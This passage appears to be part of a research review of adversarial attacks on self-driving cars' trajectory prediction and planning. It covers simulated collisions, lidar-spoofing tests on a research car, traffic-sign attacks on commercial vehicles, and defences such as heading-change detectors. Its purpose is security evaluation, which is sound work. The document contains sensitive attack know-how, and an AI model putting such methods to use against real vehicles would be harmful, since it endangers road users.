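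The best evidence that lower error means better driving comes from Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models of one design on about 447,000 hours of driving, varying the model size and the amount of training. As they used more computing power for training, displacement errors and the number of failures in simulation both fell. They point out that studies which found no such link compared models with different designs, sizes and training objectives, and that any of these differences could have hidden it.

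This result is a strong argument against dismissing displacement error altogether, but it has two limitations here. A simulated drive failed if the car caused a collision, or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Two of these three criteria measure resemblance to the human, much as ADE does. The models also planned the car's path themselves after some further training, instead of passing forecasts to a separate planner. More training may have improved both forecasting and driving without one causing the other.

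Even for a single design, prediction error can be better at ranking models than at showing whether one has improved. *ContinualDrive* (2026) tested repeated updates to learned planners. Across 12 updated versions of one planner, changes in ADE and driving score ranked the versions similarly, with a correlation of 0.77. But six of the 12 had a better ADE than the original, while all 12 did worse on all four measures of simulated driving. For a second planner, the correlation was 0.78 but dropped to 0.29 without four versions whose driving had collapsed, so error was good at revealing very bad versions but much less useful for telling the others apart.

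### Accuracy of the car's own path

Several of the most striking results concern the path a system plans for its own car, not its forecasts of other road users. Researchers often score this path by its distance from the one a human driver took. This can penalise good driving, because there is often more than one safe way through a scene.

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) describes a planner whose score on recordings improved when researchers added a network that improved the long-range part of its path. The car still carried out exactly the same manoeuvres, because that part of the path did not affect how it drove. Wang and colleagues compared seven published planners in 2026 and found a correlation of −0.36 between path error and driving score. Lower error went with better driving, as expected, but with seven planners this could easily be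 chance (p = 0.43). A score based on collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort correlated much more strongly with driving score, at 0.90 across eight planners.

Their results also show that a driving score measures more than safety. The planner SafeDrive did best of the eight at avoiding collisions and staying on the road but ranked only fifth in simulated driving, which the researchers attribute to penalties for driving too slowly.

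Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, found that planned paths were closer to the human path in simulated drives that ended in a collision (a median of 1.2 m away) than in completed drives (2.0 m). This does not mean that staying close to the human path causes crashes, because a drive that ends early gives the car less time to drift away from that path, and collisions may be more common in slow, dense traffic, where distances are smaller.

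In a more informative experiment, the same team kept the end point of each planned path but smoothed the points before it. For one driving model, VaVAM, this changed the average error by only 3 cm but raised the driving score from 23.1 to 39.6 out of 100. Before smoothing, 44% of the planned points broke limits on acceleration, turning or jerk, and afterwards none did. Such unevenness hardly affects ADE, but it makes the path hard for a car to follow. This problem does not directly apply to forecasts of other road users, because the self-driving car does not have to follow those paths.

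Yadav and Meisen (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, trained a model to recover from its own mistakes in a simulation where some of the other cars reacted to it. When the model updated its path once a second, its collision rate on nuScenes was 2.00%, compared with 2.74% for a model trained only on recordings. At a busy junction in Frankfurt, the rates were 2.08% and 10.13%. On nuScenes, the two models stayed practically the same distance from the human path throughout.

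Most of this improvement probably came from training in recovery, not from the reactive traffic. On nuScenes, the collision rate was 2.10% after training with fully reactive traffic and 2.24% after training with replayed traffic. When the models updated their paths twice a second, the reactive version did slightly worse. The final tests used replayed traffic, so they do not show how the model would perform among drivers who respond to it.

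### Giving more weight to errors that matter

Researchers have tried to keep the convenience of recorded data while giving more weight to errors that affect driving. *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation* (2021) proposed an early version of this, and *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021) extended it to errors in detecting objects. The method first learns from human driving how costly different plans are, for instance because they pass close to another car. It then calculates how much that cost changes when the forecast for each road user changes. In simplified form, the weighted error is

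$$E=\sum_j w_j e_j ,$$

where $e_j$ is the forecast error for road user $j$ and $w_j$ is that road user's influence on the plan.

Suppose an error score gives the car ahead a weight of 0.9 and a car two lanes away a weight of 0.1. If the forecast is off by 1 m for the car ahead and 5 m for the other car, the weighted error is 1.4 m. If the errors are swapped, it is 4.6 m. The unweighted average is 3 m in both cases. Cao and colleagues used a weighted score of this kind in *AdvDO*.

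Such a metric is probably a better guide to danger than plain ADE, but it still relies on recorded traffic, and Tran and colleagues object that it leaves the dynamics gap in place. In their tests, counting only the forecasts for road users who might affect the plan accounted for 17% of the mismatch with RVO and 12% with DESPOT, much less than the dynamics gap. Their method was cruder than the weighting above, so a good set of weights could still help more.

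*Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a survey, also recommends forecasts that depend on what the self-driving car does next. A planner could then compare how a neighbouring driver might respond if the car braked or kept its speed. To score such forecasts, however, researchers need to know what would have happened if the car had acted differently, which a recording cannot show.

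### What this implies for error under attack

None of these studies measured forecast error under attack, so their weak correlations do not show that such error is harmless. An attack benchmark compares the same predictor in the same scene, with and without an altered movement. Scene difficulty and computing time, which obscure the link between error and driving in other comparisons, are therefore largely the same in both runs.

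Attacks also tend to cause larger errors. The learned predictors that Bouzidi and colleagues tested had best-of-six errors of about 0.9 to 1.2 m during the simulations, so they differed by only tens of centimetres. Attacks often add a metre or more, as *AdvDO* did, and a planner that can handle small errors may not handle large ones. The 1.3 m limit is not a safety threshold for attacks, because it comes from tests of one planner with no attacker.

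Experiments that change a forecast test the question more directly. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) altered the internal signals that three driving models use to represent another vehicle's future position. In most cases they moved that position into the self-driving car's path, much like a false cut-in, and in the rest they corrected a wrong forecast. The car's plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the first model, 37 of 58 for the second and 40 of 64 for the third, or 62% overall.

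This is good evidence that a wrong forecast can change a plan but often does not. It does not show how often an attack would succeed, because the researchers changed the models' internal signals directly, which another driver could not do, and checked the resulting plan without letting the car drive it. Their method also located vehicles only to within 12.5 m squares, far too coarse to show the effect of a one-metre error.

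Jeon and colleagues also examined how two models behaved before collisions and found that both clearly emphasized the dangerous vehicle only in the last second or so. The timing of a forecast can therefore matter more than its average error, as in the 2022 attack that hid a real lane change.

A large rise in error under attack is a good reason to test the whole car, but there is no sound way to convert it into a crash probability. A small rise can still be dangerous if the error concerns the car directly ahead. Ranking predictors by their error under attack is especially risky, because the best predictor for one planner may not be the best for another.

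The dynamics gap adds further uncertainty, because it could make an attack less or more dangerous than a test on recorded data suggests. An attacker's movement computed on a recording may stop misleading the predictor once the self-driving car has reacted to the first misleading forecast. But an attacker who can see the car brake could adjust, and a driver behind who has to brake or swerve could create a danger that wasn't in the recording.

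## Attacks on a complete driving system in simulation

In a simulator, researchers can observe how a misled car continues to drive without endangering anyone. Three of the studies of adversarial trajectories described above did this at least in part, and all three report dangerous driving. But their tests were small or lacked a comparison with normal driving, and experiments on other modules suggest that a car often drives safely despite errors that look serious in isolation.

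### Braking for a false lane change

The braking figure of 12 m/s² that Zhang and colleagues report for their false cut-in seems to come from a calculation on a recorded scene, not from a simulated drive. They let the neighbouring car deviate by up to 0.5 m from its recorded path over three seconds, and applied planning logic like Apollo's to the resulting forecasts. For about a second, the forecast path crossed the self-driving car's own path, and the planner would try to stop before the crossing point. A car with speed $v$ and a distance $d$ left to stop in needs a steady deceleration of

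$$a=\frac{v^2}{2d}.$$

At 10 m/s, for example, stopping within 4.2 m requires braking at 12 m/s², while stopping within 8.3 m requires only 6 m/s². At that speed, a crossing point about four metres further away would be enough to halve the braking. This helps explain why hardening the predictor halved the braking even though it improved the forecast only modestly. By the same formula, a slightly larger error could cause much harder braking.

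In another scene, a car about 10 m ahead stayed in its lane but varied its speed. The predictor then placed it an average of 2.99 m too far back, compared with 0.22 m before the alteration, and the planning logic slowed the self-driving car to avoid a collision that would not have happened. The team does not report the deceleration but says the result could range from a drop in speed to a crash, depending on the gap. Smoothing helped in this scene but not in the one with the hidden lane change, because the altered movement there was already smooth for most of the attack.

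Zhang and colleagues also ran one attack on Apollo 6.0 in the LGSVL driving simulator. Apollo's own predictor uses two seconds of history at ten positions per second. It forecast a lane change that was not happening, and the simulated car braked. This is better evidence than the calculations because Apollo's own software produced both the forecast and the braking, but it is a single demonstration. The paper does not report how hard the car braked, how many attempts failed, whether other traffic reacted or which of Apollo's safety checks were running.

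### Collisions in replayed traffic

Cao and colleagues tested AdvDO on a much larger scale, with two planners and nuScenes traffic. One planner is rule-based and keeps to the middle of the lane. The other considers a wider range of paths and uses model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly chooses the controls that should give the best motion over the next few seconds.

In one version of the test, the car made a single six-second plan and followed it to the end. In the other, it made a new plan every half second, and the attack was designed to distort six forecasts in a row.

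| Planner | Planning | Collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Once | 26 of 150 (17%) | Never, by design |
| Rule-based | Every 0.5 s | 12 of 150 (8%) | Never, by design |
| MPC | Once | 10 of 150 (7%) | 43 of 150 (29%) |
| MPC | Every 0.5 s | 7 of 150 (5%) | 23 of 150 (15%) |

Replanning roughly halved the rule-based planner's collisions and the MPC planner's departures from the road. The difference between ten and seven collisions could easily be due to chance. A real car replans continually, so the lower figures are more relevant. Some of the improvement may have come from the attack being harder, since one movement had to distort six forecasts instead of one.

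The paper's biggest weakness is that it gives no results for the same planners without an attack, so some of these collisions might have happened anyway. In the 2025 tests by Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, which also used replayed traffic, one planner was at fault for a collision in 12% of scenes even when it knew the other road users' actual future movements. Those scenes were more interactive than average, so the two collision rates are not directly comparable, but the 2025 tests show that a simple planner can crash fairly often with perfect forecasts.

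Replayed traffic also distorts the results, because the replayed cars don't react to what the attacked car does. In one of AdvDO's examples, the attack makes the car stop and another car hits it from behind. Suppose both cars are travelling at 10 m/s, 15 m apart, and the front car brakes at 6 m/s², stopping after 8.3 m. A replayed follower continues at 10 m/s and hits it after 2.3 seconds. A human driver who reacts within a second and brakes equally hard stops with at least 5 m to spare. Some simulated rear-end collisions may therefore be near misses or ordinary stops in real traffic.

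AdvDO's search maximised the average forecast error, so a search that maximised the chance of a crash would probably have found more crashes. The paper also does not describe an anomaly detector or an independent collision check in the simulated car. A check that used the other cars' measured positions might have prevented some of the side collisions.

### A production-grade simulator

*Safe Driving Adversarial Trajectory Can Mislead* reports that its less conspicuous movements made cars brake hard in a production-grade simulator. The abstract does not give the number of scenes or the deceleration, or say whether other traffic reacted or a detector was running. The omission about the detector is the most important, given the paper's own criticism of earlier attacks. The most direct way to support that criticism would be to run old and new attacks against the same simulated car, with the same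 detector running, and compare how often each made the car brake.

| Test | Scenes | Other traffic | Detector or independent collision check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, calculations | 3 | Recorded | None described | Braking at up to 12 m/s²; a real lane change noticed 2.5 s late |
| Zhang and colleagues, Apollo 6.0 | 1 | Not stated | Not stated | Braking |
| Cao and colleagues, with replanning | 150 | Replayed | None described | Collisions in 5–8% of drives |
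| *Safe Driving Adversarial Trajectory Can Mislead* | Not in abstract | Not in abstract | Not in abstract | Hard braking |

These tests show that a misleading movement can make a planner drive dangerously, but they don't give a usable estimate of how often this would happen in a complete car.

### Why errors in one module often disappear

Researchers have studied the gap between module errors and vehicle errors mostly for perception. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, reviewed 53 papers on the security of self-driving software and found that 74.6% of the 63 attacks and defences in them had been tested only on the module concerned. Only 7.4% of those involving camera-based object detection, the most popular target, had been tested on the whole system. Reviews of neighbouring fields found whole-system tests for all attacks on drones and 94% of attacks on speech and speaker recognition.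 One reason for the difference is that a suitable test car costs about $250,000.

An error in one module may not affect how the car drives. The car may fail to detect an object that is still too far away to affect its braking, or its tracking program may keep tracking an object that the detector has briefly lost. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate that an attack on camera detection could succeed up to 98% of the time without affecting tracking.

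They demonstrated the effect with three published attacks that alter a stop sign so that a car's detector misses it. They tested each one in 45 combinations of speed, weather and light. The detector often missed the altered signs at close range, as the original papers had reported. But two attacks never made the simulated car cross the stop line, and the third did so only at 10 mph. The car had usually spotted the sign from further away, and its tracking program kept the sign in memory.

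Wang, Luo and colleagues repeated this kind of test with more realistic inputs in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023). They printed full-size altered signs, filmed them outdoors from 45 m down to 4 m, and measured how often four detectors recognised them at each distance. They then gave a simulated car the same detection rates, along with a tracking program and a planner from Apollo. For each of five combinations of attack and detector, the car made ten runs at each of three speeds from 25 to 35 mph. It never crossed the stop line, even though the attacks succeeded against the detectors about 45% of the time on average.

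Some of that 45% was not due to the attacks. The highest success rate, 71.2%, was for the detector YOLO v2 and is an average of its missed-detection rates over nine distance ranges. But YOLO v2 never recognised the unaltered sign beyond 20 m either. Averaged the same way, it missed the unaltered sign 66.4% of the time, so the attack added only about five percentage points. An attack's success rate can therefore be misleading even about the module it targets, unless researchers also report the module's error rate without the attack.

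The earlier attacks failed largely because their designers had optimised them for the wrong goal, so their failure does not show that the simulated car was robust. Wang and colleagues went on to design an attack that took the rest of the system into account, including the distance the car needs to brake. With this attack, the share of runs in which the car crossed the line rose by around 70%, which must mean percentage points, since the share was zero under the earlier attacks.

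Few attacks on prediction have gone through this kind of test. In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) screened 9,748 search results for papers that report an attack's effect on the whole vehicle, and ended with 21. Thirteen concern perception, seven concern models that go directly from sensor data to driving commands, and only one concerns prediction and planning. In that paper, the attacker tampers with the training of a controller for congested traffic, so that a particular combination of speeds and positions makes the car accelerate or brake wrongly. This is a different threat from misleading a predictor that has not been tampered with.

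The list of 21 papers is incomplete. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues kept mainly papers from the publication venues that appeared most often in their results, and their search ended in January 2024. The list omits Zhang and colleagues' 2022 paper and AdvDO, although both report simulated driving. The ratio of 21 to 9,748 papers, about 0.2%, also understates the share of attack research that tests the vehicle, because the search terms were broad enough to return a lot of unrelated work.

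### Whether the same gap protects prediction

The stop-sign results apply only partly to prediction. In those tests, the tracking program corrected the detector's mistakes, but in an attack on prediction the other car actually makes the misleading movement, so accurate tracking passes it on. Prediction is also closer to the planner, with fewer steps in between that could correct an error, and Shen and colleagues argue that prediction errors affect driving decisions more directly.

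The planner may still ignore a wrong forecast, or a newer forecast may replace it in time. AdvDO's results are consistent with this. Its attack raised AgentFormer's average displacement error (ADE) by 85%, but when the car replanned every half second, 92% of drives with the rule-based planner and 95% with the MPC planner ended without a collision. The prediction and driving experiments used different versions of the attack, so the comparison is only rough. The collision count also leaves out drives in which the car braked dangerously hard but nothing hit it, and those may be the most likely result of a false cut-in.

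An attack may have little effect on the car only because its designers chose the wrong goal for it. This lesson from the stop-sign studies probably does apply to trajectory prediction, so a low crash rate under a benchmark attack is weak evidence of safety.

### Searching for crashes directly

Some researchers search directly for traffic scenes in which the simulated car crashes, rather than measuring forecast error. They usually want to find weaknesses in the driving software, not to study attackers, but they deliberately make the other vehicles behave in hostile ways. The search has to reject unrealistic scenes, because almost any car will crash if another vehicle can teleport or drive through a wall.

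Geng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Driving in Corner Case*, built such a test for driving models that work directly from camera images. Each scene runs twice. In the first run, the surrounding vehicles follow their recorded paths while the tested model drives, and the simulator saves the route it takes. A separate prediction model, trained on real traffic, then proposes 32 possible paths for one nearby vehicle. The program gives each path a score and uses the best one in the second run. With weights $w_c$ and $w_j$, the score is

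$$\text{Score}=p\,\left(\gamma^{\,t_c-1}\right)^{w_c}e^{-w_j J}.$$

Here $p$ is the probability the prediction model assigns to the path, $t_c$ is the time step at which the path would first hit the tested car's saved route, $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1, and $J$ measures how jerky the path is. The score is higher when the collision is early and the path is probable and smooth.

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and both weights are 1. A fairly likely path ($p=0.3$) that is smooth ($J=0.1$) and collides at step 21 scores 0.033. An unlikely path ($p=0.02$) that is jerky ($J=0.8$) and collides at step 6 scores 0.005. The program chooses the first, even though its collision comes much later. But the score only penalizes implausible movements, so if all the paths that lead to a collision are rather odd, the program may still choose one.

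Geng and colleagues report that the hostile traffic sharply reduced the driving scores and completion rates of two models, UniAD and VAD. The tested car could react in the second run, so the test was closed-loop, but the hostile vehicle's path was fixed beforehand. If the car took a different route in that run, the planned collision might not happen, whereas a real attacker could adjust.

*KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses stricter filters. A trained model chooses a type of collision, one vehicle to cause it, and up to two others to limit the tested car's room to escape. The program then discards any scene that breaks the rules for road layout, traffic signals or vehicle motion, or in which a supporting vehicle also crashes. It found collisions in 92.6% of scenes, or 92.4% counting only those that also met the road rules and physical limits.

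These rates are very weak evidence of how safe a self-driving car is, because the tested car was following its recorded path and could neither brake nor steer away. Almost any vehicle that can reach that path in time can cause a collision. The paper also tested three controllers that drive the car themselves. When the car avoided a collision, the program used information about how it had done so to try again, which raised the attack's success rate by 7 to 14 percentage points.

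Repeated attempts make sense when developers want to find weaknesses, but they make it hard to estimate risk from the result. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of causing a collision, five attempts would cause at least one collision 41% of the time. An attacker on the road would often get only one attempt in a given situation.

### What a collision rate measures

*KG-ASG* reports an attack success rate of 92.6%, counting an attempt as successful if it causes a collision, whether or not any forecast was wrong. Many prediction studies use the same term for a different measure. DTP-Attack, for example, counts an attempt as successful if it shifts the forecast far enough, even if no car would have reacted.

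A collision may not show how well the prediction module works, even though it sounds closer to real harm. In the earlier example, a car cuts in at 20 m/s and immediately brakes at 8 m/s². If it moved in 5 m ahead instead of 20 m, the self-driving car would have to brake at 10 m/s², which is more than many cars can manage. Even if the predictor recognised the danger the moment the other car began to brake, the planner might be unable to avoid a collision.

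Filtering for plausible movements can make this problem worse. Geng and colleagues favour paths to which a prediction model assigns a high probability, and the tested car's predictor may well forecast such a path correctly. A crash would then point to a problem elsewhere, such as a planner that reacts too slowly. An adversarial trajectory, by contrast, has to look normal while causing the predictor to make a wrong forecast. Scene generation is therefore useful for finding weaknesses in a whole car, but it is a poor substitute for testing the prediction module.

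### When one model forecasts and plans

In newer end-to-end designs, a single model can turn camera images into a path for the car. There may be no separate forecasts to score, so researchers have to evaluate the path the car chooses. There may also be no obvious point where a detector could inspect another vehicle's track before the planner uses it.

*Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) tested four planners of this kind on NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded drives. Each planner scores a fixed set of candidate paths and selects the best one. The first test made small changes to the camera images to push the planner towards an unsafe path. The second inserted a patterned patch onto another vehicle in the images. The table shows the share of scenes in which the self-driving car was at fault in a collision. The collision rates before the attack differ between the two tests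 because they used different sets of scenes.

| Planner | Image changes: before | After | Patch: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 50.7% | 9.3% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 45.0% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 25.8% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

Unlike AdvDO's table, this one includes the rates without an attack, so the increases are much easier to interpret. They are large for the altered images and mostly smaller for the patch, which is closer to something an attacker could do on a road. But other traffic in NAVSIM does not react to the car, and the attacker had full knowledge of the model. Altering the images directly would also require access to the car's camera feed. The tests do not cover another driver moving in a misleading way.

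The study does support the point that the attacker's goal matters. For GTRS-Dense, an attack that maximised the model's own training error left the collision rate almost unchanged, at 8.0%. An attack with the same limit on image changes, but aimed at causing unsafe driving, raised it to 25.8%. The study also shows that an attack's success rate can be a poor measure of its effect on driving. On one recorded drive, a patch with a random pattern had a 100% success rate against GTRS-Aug, yet the collision rate did not change and the overall driving score hardly moved.

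None of the four planners has a separate check on the path it selects, and Bouzidi and colleagues recommend adding one. Two of them, GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense, estimate the collision risk of each candidate path, but they use the same processed images for this as for everything else, so an altered image can distort both the risk estimate and the choice of path. If an attacker instead drove another car in a misleading way, the images would still be accurate. A check based on measured positions could then stop the self-driving car from hitting the other car, though not from braking needlessly.

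## Tests on real vehicles

Simulated attacks do not show whether a real car's sensors would pass on a misleading movement, or whether the car would then brake for it. Researchers have tested parts of this process on real cars, but there seems to be no published test in which one moving car misled another's prediction module. The closest tests used a parked car or simulated attackers, and the broadest comparison with commercial products concerns traffic signs.

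### Why the other car stayed parked

An attacker driving an adversarial trajectory has to reach each position on time. At 15 m/s, a car that is a tenth of a second late is 1.5 m behind its computed position, which is more than the 1 m limit Zhang and colleagues set in 2022 for changes to any position. A steady delay may matter little because many predictors measure positions relative to the latest one, but an uneven delay changes the car's apparent movement.

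Lou, Zhu and colleagues give this difficulty as a main reason for taking a different approach in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024). They also object that earlier attacks assume the self-driving car will travel at a particular speed, which the attacker cannot control. Schumann and colleagues likewise conclude that earlier attacks tend to produce movements no real car could carry out.

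Lou and colleagues left the other car parked at the roadside and placed ordinary objects near it. The objects added points to the self-driving car's lidar scan, so its detection program detected the parked car slightly out of place or facing the wrong way. The prediction module then received a false history of the parked car and forecast that it would drive off.

The false movement exists only in the self-driving car's software, so better sensing could prevent this attack, though not one in which another driver really makes the misleading movement. The experiment therefore shows how a prediction module responds to a false history from real sensors, but not whether anyone could drive an adversarial trajectory.

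### What the 63% collision rate means

On 100 recorded nuScenes scenes, the attack reached a "collision rate" of 63%, although no car crashed, even in simulation. Lou and colleagues used the term for the share of forecasts that wrongly showed the parked car's path overlapping the self-driving car's planned path.

The 63% is also a best case for the attacker, who was allowed up to 2,000 trial runs of the car's software. The rate was 40% with 100 trial runs, and at most 31% when the researchers designed the attack on Trajectron++ and used it against AgentFormer.

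With 100 trial runs, the planner changed more than half of 400 plans in ways the paper classes as sudden braking, sudden acceleration or a lane change. But the paper counts a plan as sudden braking if it falls more than 2 m short of the original. If the plan covers three seconds, steady braking at about 0.44 m/s² is enough to cause that shortfall, so this class may include gentle slowing as well as emergency stops.

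### The research car

The team then drove a lidar-equipped research car past a parked Tesla at 5 and 10 km/h. They counted a trial as a success if the attack moved the planned path by more than 1 m on average.

| Trial | Successes |
|---|---|
| Computed object positions, 5 km/h | 9 of 10 |
| Computed object positions, 10 km/h | 9 of 10 |
| Random object positions | 0 of 10 |
| Self-driving car 1 m to one side of its expected line | 5 of 10 |
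| Objects 0.3 m out of place | 1 of 5 |

Eighteen successes in 20 trials, against none in 10, are good evidence that the computed positions caused the effect and that it can occur despite real sensor noise. The last two rows show that the effect also depended on fairly exact conditions.

In these trials, the car recorded real lidar and position data as it drove past, and the researchers fed the recordings to the driving software afterwards. The tests were therefore open-loop, and the attack never made the car itself brake.

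The speeds were also very low. A car braking at 5 m/s² from 10 km/h stops within 0.8 m, so a needless stop would put few people at risk. The result may not hold at normal speeds, because the attack focuses on one point in the road and the lidar scanned ten times a second. Between scans, a car moves 0.3 m at 10 km/h but 1.4 m at 50 km/h. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that the effect weakens once the car has passed that point, and the car may then drive normally again.

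### Whether a check would catch it

In the recorded scenes, the parked car's apparent heading sometimes reversed from one moment to the next, which no real car can do. Lou and colleagues built a detector that looks for such impossible turns. For a vehicle with speed $v$ and wheelbase $L$, the largest believable change of heading in a time $\Delta t$ is

$$\Delta h_{\max}=\frac{v\,\Delta t\,\tan\theta_{\max}}{L},$$

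where $\theta_{\max}$ is the sharpest steering angle. The detector flagged 178 of 400 attacked scenes (44.5%). Replacing the suspicious measurements with extrapolated ones reduced the collision rate from 40% to 25%.

The team set a generous limit, $\theta_{\max}$, of 1 radian (57 degrees), which is sharper than ordinary cars can steer. With a wheelbase of 2.5 m, a car that appears to move at 5 m/s can turn 89 degrees in half a second without being flagged. A stricter limit would probably catch more attacks, but the paper does not report a false positive rate, so it is unknown how many more false alarms a stricter limit would cause.

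PercepGuard, an existing detector that checks whether an object moves as its type should, flagged only 4 of the 400 scenes. An anomaly detector may therefore be of little use if it looks for the wrong kind of anomaly. Adversarial training reduced the collision rate only to 35%. Adding randomness to the detection network and running it five times reduced the rate to 18%, but took much more computing time.

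### Making the false forecast last

A planner may ignore a forecast that is wrong at only one moment. Yu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving*, tried to make the error last longer. They report the same kind of collision rate on 50 recorded nuScenes scenes. At the chosen moment, their attack's rate was 64%, compared with 42% for their re-run of Lou and colleagues' method. Averaged over four successive moments, the rates were 53% and 26%.

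The averages do not show how often the error lasted through all four moments of a scene. The share of scenes where it did cannot exceed the lowest rate at any single moment, which was 38% for the new method and 10% for the older one. A planner that reacted only to four false collisions in a row would therefore have ignored the new attack in at least 62% of scenes and the older one in at least 90%.

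The re-run may underrate the older method. There, the older attack became useless when the self-driving car deviated by only 0.1 m, because the forecast path was then further from the car's own path than it was without any attack. On the research car, the older attack still worked in half the trials after a shift of 1 m. The new method's advantage disappeared on AgentFormer, which neither attack was designed for. The rates on that model were 26% for the new method and 28% for the older one, a difference of one scene in 50.

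Cars that rely on cameras can make a similar mistake. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, digitally added a pattern to another vehicle in recorded nuScenes images. The detection error grew to an average of 0.52 m over three frames, and the forecasts moved by about 3 m. In scenes not used to design the pattern, the planner commanded braking of at least 3 m/s² in 55% or 62% of cases, depending on the tracking, prediction and planning software.

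The paper's headline success rate of 87.5% is weaker evidence, because it represents seven of eight scenes and the researchers designed the pattern on those same scenes. The pattern also depended heavily on the detection software. Against a detector it was not designed for, the largest average shift by the last frame was 0.13 m. Ju and colleagues caution that recorded data may not capture real-world conditions.

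### A real car with simulated attackers

*EL-Attack* (Bai, Tian and colleagues, 2025) also used a moving attacker, but simulated it. The test platform connected a real car, running Autoware with a prediction network called TNT, to a virtual scene containing the attacking vehicles.

They describe what happened on four road layouts:

- On a curve, the car broke traffic rules and got stuck.
- On a straight road, the forecast looked like a U-turn and the car made an emergency stop.
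- At a crossroads, the car misjudged the vehicles around it.
- At a T-junction, false forecasts of lane changes left it less room to drive.

The paper does not report success rates for these tests, the car's speed, how hard it braked, or how it drove on the same layouts without an attack. The descriptions show that a wrong forecast can affect a real car's driving, but not how often this happens.

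This test and the one by Lou and colleagues have complementary strengths and weaknesses. Even together, they do not cover every step of an attack, because neither shows both that a real driver could make the misleading movement and that another car's sensors would measure it accurately enough.

| Test | Other vehicle | Sensor data | Did the car act on the forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lou and colleagues, research car | Real, parked | Real | No |
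| Yu and colleagues | Recorded, parked | Recorded, with simulated lidar points | No |
| Ju and colleagues | Recorded | Recorded images, altered digitally | No |
| Bai and colleagues, mixed platform | Simulated, moving | Simulated attackers | Yes |

Bai and colleagues also used recorded Argoverse traffic to compare attacks, testing each one 250 times. They measured how often the altered movement looked like dangerous driving, using a score from the 2024 paper that criticised earlier attacks as too conspicuous.

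| Attack | VectorNet: looked dangerous | VectorNet: succeeded | TNT: looked dangerous | TNT: succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (2022) | 89.6% | 49.6% | 52.4% | 11.6% |
| AdvDO | 57.6% | 47.2% | 22.0% | 15.6% |
| SA-Attack | 21.2% | 85.2% | 12.0% | 72.4% |
| EL-Attack | 6.0% | 89.2% | 3.2% | 87.6% |

These figures support the criticism of the 2022 method. They also suggest that replacing it with less conspicuous attacks would not make predictors look safer, since the two least conspicuous attacks succeeded most often. However, the team that made the comparison included its own attack, and the score is not a detector from a real car. In a test of a third predictor, none of the unaltered movements looked dangerous, but even 250 movements would be too few to show that the false positive rate is low enough for a real car.

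### Academic attacks on cars in the shops

The best evidence on commercial products comes from traffic sign recognition, a simpler task than trajectory prediction. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested cars that read road signs with a camera and display them to the driver. They used four recent models from a list of five, made by Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai, and did not disclose which four.

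The team drove each car at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, towards signs altered to make a detector miss them. They used three published attack methods, computing each on two public detection models. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which made five functions to test. The team ran each of the 30 combinations of method, model and function three times. The cars recognised the unaltered signs in every run.

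The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, both involving the stop-sign function of the same car, it worked in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the original papers for public models other than the one used to design the attack.

The published rates also poorly predicted which attack would work on a product. The method with the highest rate, 89.8%, never succeeded, while the one with the lowest, 18.9%, always fooled the vulnerable function when the team computed the attack on one of the two public models.

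Three runs are too few to rule out occasional success. An attack that works 63% of the time would still fail three times in a row about 5% of the time. The team estimates that the results apply to at least 33.2% of such systems sold in the US in 2023. That estimate is generous, because it includes all sales by five brands, and the team tested only one model from each of four.

### Why remembering a sign makes it harder to hide

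Wang and colleagues investigated why the attacks did so much worse on products. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory and cleared it only after passing its position, however long that took.

Suppose that the approach to a sign consists of five moments, at each of which the car could detect and remember it. An attack that hides a real sign has to work at all five, because one correct detection is enough for the car to remember the sign. An attack that fakes a sign has to work only once. If each attack has a 50% chance at each moment, independently of the others, then

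$$P_{\text{hide}}=0.5^5\approx 3\%,\qquad P_{\text{fake}}=1-0.5^5\approx 97\%.$$

Averaging over the moments would give both attacks a 50% success rate. More generally, if an attack works at moment $i$ with probability $p_i$, hiding succeeds overall with probability $\prod_i p_i$ and faking with probability $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$.

The team applied this reasoning to the published attacks. Against the models they were designed for, the three hiding attacks worked in 48% to 87% of frames, but their estimated chance of hiding the sign throughout the approach was only 5% to 45%. For two attacks from the same paper, used against models they were not designed for, the estimates were 12% for hiding a sign and 64% for faking one. The team calculated these estimates from public models and did not test fake signs on the commercial cars.

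The formulas assume that success at each moment is independent of success at the others. In practice, a pattern that fools a detector at 20 m may be more likely to fool it at 15 m. If the five moments always had the same outcome, hiding and faking would both succeed 50% of the time. In a real car, the difference between their success rates is probably between zero and what the formulas give.

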